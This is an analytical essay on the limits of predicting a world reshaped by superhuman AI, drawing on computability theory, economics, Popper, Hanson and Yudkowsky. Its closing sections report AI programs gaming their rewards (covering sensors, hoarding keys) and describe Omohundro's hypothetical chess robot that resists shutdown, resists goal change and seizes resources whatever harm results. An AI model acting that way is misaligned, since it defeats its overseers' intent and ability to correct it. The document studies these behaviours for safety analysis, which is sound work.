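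Diagonalisation works only because whoever constructs the sequence has access to the predictions. Eclipses do not depend on what astronomers forecast, so diagonalisation does not limit how well astronomers can predict them. Access also matters much more than intelligence. If a superintelligence has to announce which hand a child will raise, the child can listen and raise the other one. A superhuman mind that could read our forecasts could deliberately prove them wrong, as could anyone else with the same access.

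### Legg's theorem

To say how complex a sequence must be to defeat a given predictor, we need a measure of complexity. The usual one is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives the example of "01" repeated a thousand times, which is 2,000 characters long but can be printed by a very short program. The results of 2,000 coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because each program produces only one string and there are far fewer short programs than strings. The choice of programming language changes the measure by no more than a fixed amount.

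Write K(*x*) for the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*. A program that produces the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines that run it and reverse its answer. So

K(defeating sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of those few lines and is the same for every predictor. The sequence is barely more complex than the predictor it defeats, and it may be much simpler.

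Legg wanted to know whether a short program could nevertheless be a very powerful predictor. He allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. He also allowed it to make mistakes, and counted it as having learned a sequence if after some point it was always right. His theorem is that

if a predictor *p* can learn every computable sequence of complexity at most *n*, then K(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where *c* depends on neither *n* nor *p*. To prove it, construct the sequence that *p* always gets wrong. Since *p* never learns this sequence but learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence must have a complexity greater than *n*. But its complexity is at most K(*p*) + *c*. Therefore K(*p*) + *c* is greater than *n*, which is the theorem.

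This bound is nearly the best possible, because Legg also describes a predictor that can learn all these sequences and has a complexity only slightly above *n*. It runs every program of up to *n* bits side by side and takes its guess from one whose output has matched the sequence so far. Its code includes the number of programs that never stop producing output, so that it doesn't wait forever for those that have stopped. Writing that number down takes about *n* bits, which accounts for most of the predictor's complexity.

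The theorem is about learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity, so it differs from the similar-sounding claim about the boxes. Legg shows that a simple predictor can learn particular sequences far more complex than itself, so it is not true in general that a system cannot predict a more complex one. For example, a million random bits repeated forever form a sequence with a complexity of about a million, yet a program of a few lines that looks for repetition will eventually get every bit right.

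The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are also very unusual. Legg proves that one short predictor can learn any sequence if some program computes its *n*th bit within 2ⁿ steps for all *n* beyond some point. A sequence it cannot learn must therefore exceed the 2ⁿ limit infinitely often. Kurzweil imagines a civilization in 2099 that performs 10⁶⁰ calculations per second. If it made one decision every second, it would stay within the limit after about 200 decisions, and the short predictor would eventually learn to predict its decisions, provided that nothing outside the civilization influenced them.

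This is of little help to forecasters, because the short predictor is too slow to be practical. To guess the bit after the *n*th, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. Guessing the bit after the hundredth therefore takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, and each further bit takes four times as many. Nobody can say in advance how many mistakes the predictor will make before it settles on the right program. Legg's results describe what is possible with unlimited time, which real forecasters do not have.

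Kolmogorov complexity does not measure intelligence. The results of a million coin tosses have about as much complexity as a million bits can have, but tossing a coin takes no intelligence. A program that played perfect chess could be short, since it would need only the rules and an instruction to search every line of play to the end. Given enough time, it would never lose to Deep Blue, whose program was much longer, but calculating a single move would take longer than the age of the universe. A mind can therefore be far more capable than ours without being more complex in Legg's sense, so his theorem does not rank people and superintelligences.

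### When the answer takes too long to compute

According to the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of problems that a computer can solve in time proportional to *n*² log² *n* but not in time proportional to *n*², where *n* is the length of the input.

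The proof uses diagonalisation with a time limit. A program called Contrary takes the text of another program as its input. If the text has length *n*, Contrary runs the other program on that same text for up to *n*² steps. It answers "no" if the other program has answered "yes" by then, and otherwise answers "yes". Suppose that a program called Fast always gives the same answers as Contrary but never needs more than *n*² steps. When Contrary receives the text of Fast, Fast finishes within the limit and Contrary gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption. So no program that always finishes within *n*² steps can match Contrary on every input. Contrary itself takes a little longer than *n*² steps, because it has to simulate the other program and count the steps.

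This is a proven limit that even a superintelligence could not get around. Zwirn and Delahaye use it to show that no general method can find out what an arbitrary program will do in substantially fewer steps than the program itself takes. But many individual programs do have shortcuts. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time needs about a million steps, while the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in a few steps. The theorem proves that some problems have no such shortcut, but it doesn't show that any particular forecasting problem is one of them.

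### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram believes that shortcuts for predicting complex behavior are rare. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a system *computationally irreducible* if the only way to predict it is to go through almost as many steps as the system does. He concludes that there can be "no easy theory for almost any behavior that seems to us complex".

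His favourite example, rule 30, starts with a row of 0s that contains a single 1. To get the next row, look at each cell and its two neighbours. If the cell or its right-hand neighbour is 1, the cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value. Otherwise it takes the same value as its left-hand neighbour. Leaving out the 0s at each end, the first five rows are

1
111
11001
1101111
110010001

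The middle cells of these rows are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The rest of the column looks like the results of coin tosses, and it did not settle into a repeating pattern in the first billion rows. Working out the *n*th middle cell by running the rule takes about *n*² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell.

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the middle column of Rule 30. One was whether finding the *n*th cell takes effort at least proportional to *n*. That question was still open in September 2026, although Rule 30 seems as likely as any process to have no shortcut. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes new ways to represent the pattern but gives no minimum effort for finding a middle cell, and *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) doesn't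 answer any of the three questions.

Irreducibility is still a conjecture for most of the systems to which people apply it, partly because it is hard to define exactly. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) calls a function irreducible if every program that computes its *n*th value has to compute something close to all the earlier values along the way. The paper gives several likely candidates but says that a rigorous proof for any of them is "currently out of reach".

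In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld say that rule 110, a relative of rule 30, has been proven to be irreducible. Their reason is that rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can imitate any computer program if given a suitable starting row. Universality rules out a method that skips far ahead from every starting row, but not shortcuts from particular rows. For instance, a row of 0s stays a row of 0s forever.

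*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that Wolfram does not seem to say whether shortcuts do not exist or are just unknown. The history of π shows why the difference matters. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that nobody could compute a distant digit of π without computing all the digits before it. Wolfram himself recounts how Simon Plouffe discovered in 1995 a method that skips the earlier digits. It works on binary digits, and it still takes effort at least proportional to the digit's position.

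Even if Wolfram is right about irreducibility, it is not specific to greater minds, since rule 30 is unpredictable and has no intelligence. Zwirn observes that beings who could run thousands of steps in their heads would be less surprised by such systems than we are, but would still meet systems they could not predict. Irreducibility would therefore limit a superintelligence's forecasts as well as ours. A forecaster can still predict an irreducible system by simulating it faster than it runs. Meteorologists compute tomorrow's weather step by step in this way, but we would be too slow to do the same for a superhuman mind.

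### Proofs about AI and other agents

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, applies the argument about copying Deep Blue to superintelligence. He assumes that anyone who could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as it is, which by definition no person can be. He leaves out the conditions the chess version needed, such as the prediction coming in time to be used. His proof, too, rules out only predictions that are right about every decision, and he accepts that people may still do better than chance.

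Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that our surprise at a system's behavior should grow in proportion to how much smarter it is than us. He gives no proof, and there seem to be counterexamples. Dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, though chimpanzees are probably closer to us in intelligence. His conclusion that completely safe AI is impossible requires the further premise that nobody can be sure an AI is safe without foreseeing everything it does.

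Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, under which no method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given kind of behaviour, such as printing a certain word. The theorem extends Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Both theorems still allow exact answers about individual programs. The same is true of individual patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Zwirn notes that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will eventually die out. But one small pattern, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps, so anyone can work out where it will be after a million steps if nothing is in its way.

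More recent impossibility proofs also do not rely on superior intelligence. Altman (2026), in *A Predictor-Impossibility Theorem and Applications*, shows that no single computable method can correctly predict every member of a family of sets he calls stage languages. *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (2026) gives a similar proof, using a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that lets a program refer to its own text. If a universal predictor existed, one could write a program that looked up the prediction about itself and did something else. This is diagonalisation again, and it works whether or not the program is intelligent. Altman also claims to have settled the P versus NP problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, so his paper should be treated with caution until other specialists have checked it.

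In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combines two older limits and claims no new ones. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can prove or disprove every statement it can express. Chaos theory shows that in some systems small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, for example, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. This second limit rests on the premise that nobody can measure with infinite precision, which applies to a superintelligence forecasting the weather as much as to us.

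*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) is more useful for the question of superhuman minds, because it gives an exact condition for when an observer can predict what an AI will do in a new situation. The observer has seen the AI's past decisions but does not know its internal model of what causes what. For example, a medical AI might always have prescribed a certain drug to patients with a fever. Its model might represent the fever as a sign of an infection that the drug cures, or it might represent the drug only as a way to lower the temperature. Both models fit the AI's past behaviour, but if a nurse starts cooling patients with ice before the AI sees them, the AI will still prescribe the drug under the first model and not under the second. Whenever the paper's condition fails, at least two models fit the past behaviour but lead to different decisions in the new situation,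 and no observer, however intelligent, can tell from behaviour alone which one the AI has.

This limit comes from missing information, so it applies however intelligent the machine is. It is also partial, because past behaviour can show that some actions would clearly be wrong under every model that fits the evidence, which lets the observer rule them out. Better evidence about the AI's internal model would rule out more.

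### A gas and its molecules

Most of these theorems set a very high standard for prediction. Legg's predictor fails if it never stops making mistakes on even one sequence, and a program fails to solve Contrary's problem if it gets even one input wrong. People who plan for the future ask for much less. They can tolerate some wrong forecasts, and they often want to know only a total or an average.

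Physicists predict a gas very well by asking only for averages. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of a molecule in the air of an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the pressure of the air follows a simple law,

*pV* = *nRT*,

where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* the temperature above absolute zero and *R* a constant, about 8.31 in standard units. For one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) in 24 litres at 20 °C, the law gives

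*p* = 8.31 × 293 / 0.024 ≈ 101,000 pascals,

which is ordinary atmospheric pressure. If someone halves the volume and keeps the temperature the same, the pressure doubles. Nobody needs to know where any molecule is.

The law works because pressure is the combined effect of a huge number of tiny impacts on the walls. When *N* independent quantities are added together, their random variations largely cancel, and the relative variation in the total is roughly 1/√*N*. For 6 × 10²³ molecules, that is about one part in a trillion. Adding more molecules makes the pressure steadier, even though each molecule is no easier to follow.

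*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) uses the gas law to argue that Wolfram's message is misleading, because irreducibility merely reflects our failure to find the right variables. The middle column of rule 30 partly supports this. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells in its first billion, about 25,000 more than half. The number of heads in a billion tosses of a fair coin would typically differ from half by about 16,000. Nobody has a quick way to find the next cell, or a proof that black and white will stay in balance, but about half of the next million cells will very likely be black.

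Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for simpler descriptions of the 256 rules of Rule 30's type. There are 256 because each of the eight possible patterns of three neighbouring cells can lead to a 0 or a 1. For each rule, they grouped cells into blocks, threw away some of the detail, and checked whether what remained followed a rule of its own. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if we divide the row into blocks of three cells, we can easily predict which blocks will be completely black. A block is completely black three steps later only if it and the blocks on both sides are completely black now, so solid black regions shrink at a steady rate.

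Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules, though some of these descriptions were themselves complex. Rule 30 was among the 16 for which they found none, and they did not know whether more computing power would have helped. So *Mastering Uncertainty* goes too far in suggesting that the right variables always exist. Some of the descriptions they did find were useless. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so one can safely predict that no block of five cells will contain it after the first step, but they admit that this is trivial. We might likewise be able to make reliable coarse predictions about a superhuman civilization but learn nothing we want to know from them.

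The gas example shows that a whole can be predictable when its parts are not, but it does not show that a world run by superhuman minds would be predictable. The molecules' variations cancel out because the molecules move almost independently. If one mind decided how to produce most of the world's energy, no other errors would offset a forecaster's mistake about that decision. Many minds with separate aims might be more like a gas, as long as they did not copy one another or react together to the same news. People may also change course when an economist publishes a forecast of prices, whereas publishing a forecast of a gas's pressure does not affect its molecules.

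## Why models fitted to the past fail when the actors change

A forecasting model fitted to people's past behaviour can fail badly when their circumstances change, even if nobody involved has become more intelligent. Air molecules respond to a smaller container in the same way every time, but people have reasons for what they do, and new circumstances may give them reasons to act differently.

### The Lucas critique

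Economists in the 1960s knew that unemployment tended to be lower in years when prices rose faster, a relation they called the Phillips curve. They built it into their statistical models, and simulations with those models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that nobody could judge a new policy from such simulations, however well the models fitted the past.

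In his explanation, a firm sees the price of its own product at once but learns about prices in general only later. When it can suddenly charge more, it doesn't know whether customers want its product more or whether all prices are rising, so it produces somewhat more and hires people. Inflation that everyone expects has no such effect. With invented numbers, and everything in per cent, the true relation might be

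unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose that inflation has varied around 2 per cent for twenty years and that people expect 2 per cent. A modeller who leaves out expectations will find

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation,

which is exactly right for every one of those years. If the government now asks about inflation of 6 per cent, the formula gives unemployment of 3 per cent. It may even hold for a while. But once people expect 6 per cent, unemployment is back at 5, and the country has higher inflation with nothing to show for it. The modeller measured everything correctly, and another hundred years of data from the old policy would not have helped.

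Lucas showed with a second example that such errors can be large. An investment tax credit lets firms deduct part of the price of new machines from their tax. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and the firm could earn 14 per cent on its money elsewhere (the rates Lucas used). After a year the firm has given up $1,140 and owns a machine worth $850, so the year's use has cost it $290. A permanent credit of 10 per cent lowers the price of a new machine to $900 and the value of the used one to $765, so the year costs $1,026 − $765 = $261, a saving of $29. If the credit will end after a year, the used machine is still worth $850, and the year costs $1,026 − $850 = $176, a saving of $114.

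Firms have about four times as much reason to buy now if they expect an investment tax credit to end. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of American tax policy assuming that firms regard every change as permanent. Lucas calculated that introducing a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as their method implied. The figure is higher than four because firms also put off buying in years when they hope for a credit later.

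Lucas thought people's behaviour could be predicted. He praised the short-term forecasts of his day, which did well because forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit recent results. That works until a new policy changes behaviour abruptly. For longer forecasts, he recommended using what people want and know to work out how they would respond to a rule they understand. He thought outsiders could predict those responses only if they and the people involved expected the same kinds of events.

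Economists have to measure how far behaviour shifts in each case. When Olivier Blanchard examined the American Phillips curve in 1984, after the Federal Reserve had turned sharply against inflation, he found little sign that the curve had moved. Lucas's remedy also has a gap. It models citizens as making choices but the government as merely following a rule, so it leaves out the government's choices, which can change too. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon used Lucas's own logic to make this objection.

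### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A tax credit can change behaviour without anyone discovering anything. Discoveries change it as well, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought that they put the course of history beyond prediction. His target was "historicism", the belief that history follows laws from which one can foretell its next stages. Marxism was his chief example. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had developed his main objections by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the argument is:

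1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.

*Therefore* nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supported the second premise by arguing that if we could predict today what we will first learn tomorrow, we would already know it today. He applied this to calculating machines as well as people, so a superhuman mind could not foresee its own discoveries either.

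The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the idea in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realizes that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it later.

Both arguments count against anyone who claims to predict the full content of a discovery. But a forecast about the growth of knowledge can also cover when discoveries come, how many there are and what people do with them. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its scientists planned to read the three billion or so letters of human DNA within 15 years. They finished in 2003, apart from some gaps. Nobody could have written the letters down in 1990, yet the forecast date was only two years out. This was an unusually favourable case,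 because the scientists already knew roughly how to do the work, unlike the campaigners who hoped in 1971 for a cure for cancer by 1976.

Research can grow at a regular pace even when its content is a surprise. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) cites counts by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in which the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750. Someone who extended that trend from 1850 would have predicted about a hundred times as many journals by 1950, and would have been roughly right, although nobody in 1850 had any idea of relativity or quantum theory.

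MacIntyre's example also depends on the wheel being easy to make once someone has thought of it. But Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites that stay above one spot on the equator in 1945, nineteen years before anyone put one there. Even without thinking of the wheel, a Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

A defender of Popper can answer that such a vague forecast would have been little use to someone who needed to know about chariots or watermills. That is often true, but people have sometimes foreseen a discovery's effects while being wrong about its content. In a 1914 novel, H. G. Wells described aeroplanes dropping atomic bombs on cities. He had the physics wrong, since his bombs went on exploding for weeks, but he was right that one such weapon could ruin a city. Nearly twenty years later Ernest Rutherford,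 who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Novelists make many guesses, so one success is poor evidence of skill, but it does show that people can sometimes foresee a discovery's effects without knowing its content.

Popper restricted his conclusion in the same preface. He accepted that economists and others can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out forecasts of history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. This restricted argument is hard to fault, but it applied equally in 1757, because people have never known what would be discovered later. Popper therefore gives no reason to think that forecasting is different during the transition.

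It would become special if discoveries came much faster. Suppose machines made a century's worth of discoveries in a year. A forecast that reached one year past the transition would then have to account for as much new knowledge as an ordinary forecast for the next hundred years. Speed alone would cause this, even if we could understand every discovery once somebody had explained it. But anyone who defends the unpredictability thesis this way is predicting how fast knowledge will grow, and so must give up the broad reading of Popper's second premise.

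### Forecasts that people hear

Sometimes people react to the forecast itself. A report that a bank will fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Von Foerster apparently hoped that his forecast of an infinite population would instead prevent what it described.

It may seem that nobody could ever publish a correct forecast in such a case, since every correction would provoke a new reaction. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that this is wrong if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in behaviour. Imagine a city where drivers can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. Each morning the radio forecasts the share of drivers, *x*, who will take the bridge. Drivers avoid crowds, so the actual share is

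0.7 − 0.4*x*.

If the radio forecasts 0.7, only 0.42 of the drivers take the bridge, so the forecast is wrong. A correct forecast *x* must satisfy *x* = 0.7 − 0.4*x*, so 1.4*x* = 0.7 and *x* = 0.5, which means that a forecast of half the drivers taking the bridge comes true.

The same reasoning works for any continuous reaction. Let *f*(*x*) be the share that results from forecasting *x*. Since a share lies between 0 and 1, *f*(0) is at least 0 and *f*(1) is at most 1, so the difference *f*(*x*) − *x* is zero or more when *x* is 0 and zero or less when *x* is 1. A continuous quantity cannot change sign without passing through zero, so the difference is zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast comes true. A theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

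If the reaction to a forecast is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose all drivers follow one navigation app, which sends everybody through the tunnel if the forecast for the bridge is 0.5 or more, and everybody over the bridge otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong, for the same reason that a predictor is always wrong about a sequence built by diagonalisation against it. A large crowd tends to react smoothly because its members change their minds at different forecast values. If one superhuman mind made most of the important decisions, its reactions might be as abrupt as the app's. Keeping the forecast secret would not help if that mind could work out what we would predict.

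Grunberg and Modigliani's result does not identify the correct forecast, and there may be more than one. In the bank example, "everyone will withdraw their money" and "hardly anyone will" could each come true if people believed it, so whoever publishes the forecast is partly choosing the outcome. To find a correct forecast in advance, the forecaster also has to know how people will react to it, which usually means studying their past behaviour and so running into Lucas's problem again.

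The radio station could manage without that knowledge, because it can try again every day. If it starts with 0.7 and then always announces the previous day's result, it will forecast 0.42, 0.53 and 0.49 on the next three days. Each error is 0.4 times as large as the one before, so the forecasts approach 0.5. The transition would happen only once, so nobody could get closer to the right forecast by repeated correction.

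### Treating past upheavals as data

If fitted relations break down at each great change, a forecaster can look for a pattern in the changes. Hanson did this with estimates of world economic output over two million years. He modelled this history as a series of growth modes. Within each mode, output doubles at regular intervals until a much faster mode takes over. Past transitions can then serve as evidence about the next one.

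He tried two ways of combining the modes. The simpler was to add them together. The one he preferred lets a new mode blend with the old one either suddenly or gradually. These are the doubling times in the May 2000 version of his paper:

| Growth mode | Preferred fit | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | none | 58 years |
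| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 0.05 to 4 years |

Hanson added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. In the preferred fit, each of the three transitions between modes shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives the forecast of about two weeks.

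The two fits match the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent. Yet the doubling times they allow for the next mode range from about nine days to four years, so the data cannot show whether growth would be very fast or far faster still. A single curve of von Foerster's kind fits much worse, with an average error of 10 per cent, and reaches infinity in 2004.

Hanson's own forecast varied. In his June 1998 post *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published the same month, he used a model of investment, and historical trends suggested a switch to fast growth in about a century and a half. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he wrote that growth had become about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry, and that another such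 jump would make output double in a week to a month. But dividing that article's 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range is correct only if the starting point is the six-year doubling time from his earlier fit.

He also checked how well the models would have forecast the twentieth century from data up to 1900. The simple sum implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred fit implied only 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred fit has also done badly since 2000. In that fit, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when the economy should be growing at the average of the two modes' rates, doubling about every 12 or 13 years. World output grew by some 3 to 3.5 per cent a year in the 2010s, a rate that doubles it every 20 to 23 years.

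These checks concern growth within a mode. The method can also be tested on a transition, the industrial revolution, using the figures from 2008. Someone in 1700 who knew only that farming had made growth 250 times faster would have expected the next mode to double output every 900/250 = 3.6 years. Doubling actually took about 15 years, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of four, compared with a factor of 60 for someone who assumed no change. The method does worse on dates. A forecaster who expected the farming economy to double nine times before industry took over, as the hunting economy had before farming, would have put the industrial revolution about 1,800 years too late, because farming output doubled only seven times.

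The numbers are also much less reliable than they look. Only two of Hanson's 54 data points fall before about 10,000 BC, and both are population estimates based largely on genetics. For most of the later period, the economic historian Bradford DeLong estimated production from population. Someone who had built a statistical model of this kind wrote in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may teach us no more than an informal argument would. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should extend the long acceleration or the more recent stagnation.

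### Minds of one design

Yudkowsky made a more basic objection when he debated Hanson online in 2008. He complained that such statistics all come from "human neurons running at the same speed" (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013). A trend is a safe guide only while its causes stay the same. He noted that house prices fell after a long rise without any great change in what drives them, and replacing the minds that do the research would be a far greater change.

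Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, connects this objection with the Lucas critique. He contrasts it with what psychologists call the *outside view*, which means forecasting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall last year's date than if they imagine this year's shopping step by step. Yudkowsky accepts such results but thinks they do not carry over when the underlying causes change. He imagines chip designers who think a million times faster than humans, so that they get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. He asks whether anybody would still expect them to need eighteen months for the next generation of chips.

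Yudkowsky is still confident that progress would speed up, though he declines to say by how much. His objection therefore casts doubt on Hanson's doubling times but supports a rough prediction about the same period.

Hanson replied that he saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. He preferred concepts that economists had already applied to many different events, and he thought Yudkowsky still had to show that his newer ones were reliable. Both accepted that long-term trends are evidence, but not strong evidence, of what will happen.

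Hanson's data are still relevant, although the constancy of the human brain is a good reason for caution. People with much the same brains have lived in economies that doubled every 224,000 years and in economies that doubled every 15 years. So growth depends heavily on other things, such as tools, institutions and the number of people exchanging ideas, and Hanson's data cover large changes in those. His earliest growth mode also covers a period when brains were changing, but he measures that mode by brain size and the later ones by output, and he admits that the two are not directly comparable.

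The two men also disagreed about which past events the transition would resemble. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard and preferred to compare the transition to the first self-replicating molecules and the arrival of human brains. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he doubts that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking. He considers farming important mainly because it led to trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. More accurate figures for ancient output would not settle this.

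Even if every speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution, as Hanson assumes, three draws are weak evidence about the fourth. The next speed-up is equally likely to take any rank among the four, so it has a one in four chance of being the largest and a one in four chance of being the smallest. There is thus a one in two chance that the next doubling time will fall outside the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "remarkably precise". Without the doubtful transition from the growth of brains, only two draws remain, and the chance that the next one falls outside their range rises to two thirds.

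The three transitions are good evidence that growth can become many times faster, so it would be rash to assume the present rate will last. But they are too few and too different to support a date or a forecast in weeks.

### Breaks without greater minds

Vinge thought human models would fail because we couldn't understand superhuman minds. Models fitted to the past could fail just as badly if the new minds were no cleverer than we are. In his 2008 article, Hanson imagines computers that run detailed copies of human brains. Building the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, but he thinks its first copy might cost only millions and the millionth a few thousand or less. He expects this to speed up economic growth enormously, even if the copies never think better than the people they came from. Past wage data come from a world where raising and educating a worker takes about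 twenty years. A formula fitted to those data would not help predict wages once an employer could copy a trained worker in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example of a break in history, the first molecule that copied itself, involved no intelligence. For billions of years before it, stars had formed and burned out without passing anything on to later stars. He argues that nobody could have predicted what followed by extending past trends, and he doubts he would have foreseen animals even if he had watched the molecule begin to copy itself.

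Greater intelligence is therefore one of several causes of structural change, which makes part of Vinge's case easier to defend. If the transition changes who makes most decisions, and how fast, many fitted models will fail whether or not a lesser mind can represent a greater one. Forecasts made before the change about the period after it would then be less accurate than their time horizon alone explains, as Hanson required in 1998.

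But the argument applies only to relationships that depend on how people made decisions in the past. A forecaster who sees the change coming can leave those out and build on whatever is likely to persist. When Lucas predicted how firms would respond to a new tax rule, he assumed that they would still want profits and that their machines would wear out at the same rate as before. To forecast the period after the transition, a forecaster would need separate grounds for any belief about what the new minds want or can do.

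## What goals and natural limits still let us predict

Even if no current trend continues past the transition, a forecaster can ask what the new minds will want and what they will be unable to do. Commentators in the 1998 debate tried to answer both questions. Predictions based on goals are more informative than those based on limits, but they require assumptions about minds that nobody has built, whereas predictions based on limits rely mostly on physics and mathematics.

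### The track hypothesis

Bostrom based a forecasting method on his point that a powerful mind will tend to bring about what it values. He thought the first superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, so he suggested listing the values that many of the most influential people will plausibly hold when it is created. Each value has an *attractor*, his term for a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value favours. He called this the *track hypothesis* because events would run along one of a few tracks, each ending at an attractor.

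Suppose the likely builders of a superhuman mind are a government that wants to stay in power, a company that wants to please its customers, and a sect that wants to fill the universe with happy minds. A forecaster who gave them a 50, 40 and 10 per cent chance of building one first would already be predicting something about the world after the transition, using evidence from budgets, laws and hiring before it. The best feature of Bostrom's idea is that it replaces a question about superhuman minds with one about people, whom we have some experience of predicting.

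We can predict a superintelligence's goals from its builders' values only if they succeed in giving it those values. In 1998 Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. But in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π would probably be easier to build than one whose goal is human welfare. If builders can produce goals they never intended, a list of their values leaves out some of the goals a machine might have.

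Small mistakes of this kind have already happened. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a program that was rewarded for keeping the number of dry tomatoes it could see low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests. Someone who knew exactly what the programmers wanted would have wrongly predicted what both programs did.

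A superintelligence might also have a goal that we could not put into words, just as Conitzer's ants had no concept of a farm. Even if we can state its goal, we may not know what the world will look like once the superintelligence achieves it. When we predict that a stronger chess player will win, we know what the win will look like because the rules define checkmate. Bostrom asked what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible, and he offered no answer. We could predict such a universe without knowing whether it would contain anything like a person.

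### Aims that serve almost any goal

A forecaster who doesn't know a mind's final goal may still be able to predict some of its intermediate goals. A bank can expect its customers to want money without knowing what each one is saving for. An aim that serves almost any final goal is called a *convergent subgoal*. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share several of these subgoals. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

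Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates the argument with a robot that wants only to play chess. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more games, or from changing its goal to draughts, because it would then neglect chess. Faster hardware and more energy would help it play better, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it harms in getting them. All of this follows from the robot wanting to play chess and seeing what leads to more of it, without any fear of death or greed.

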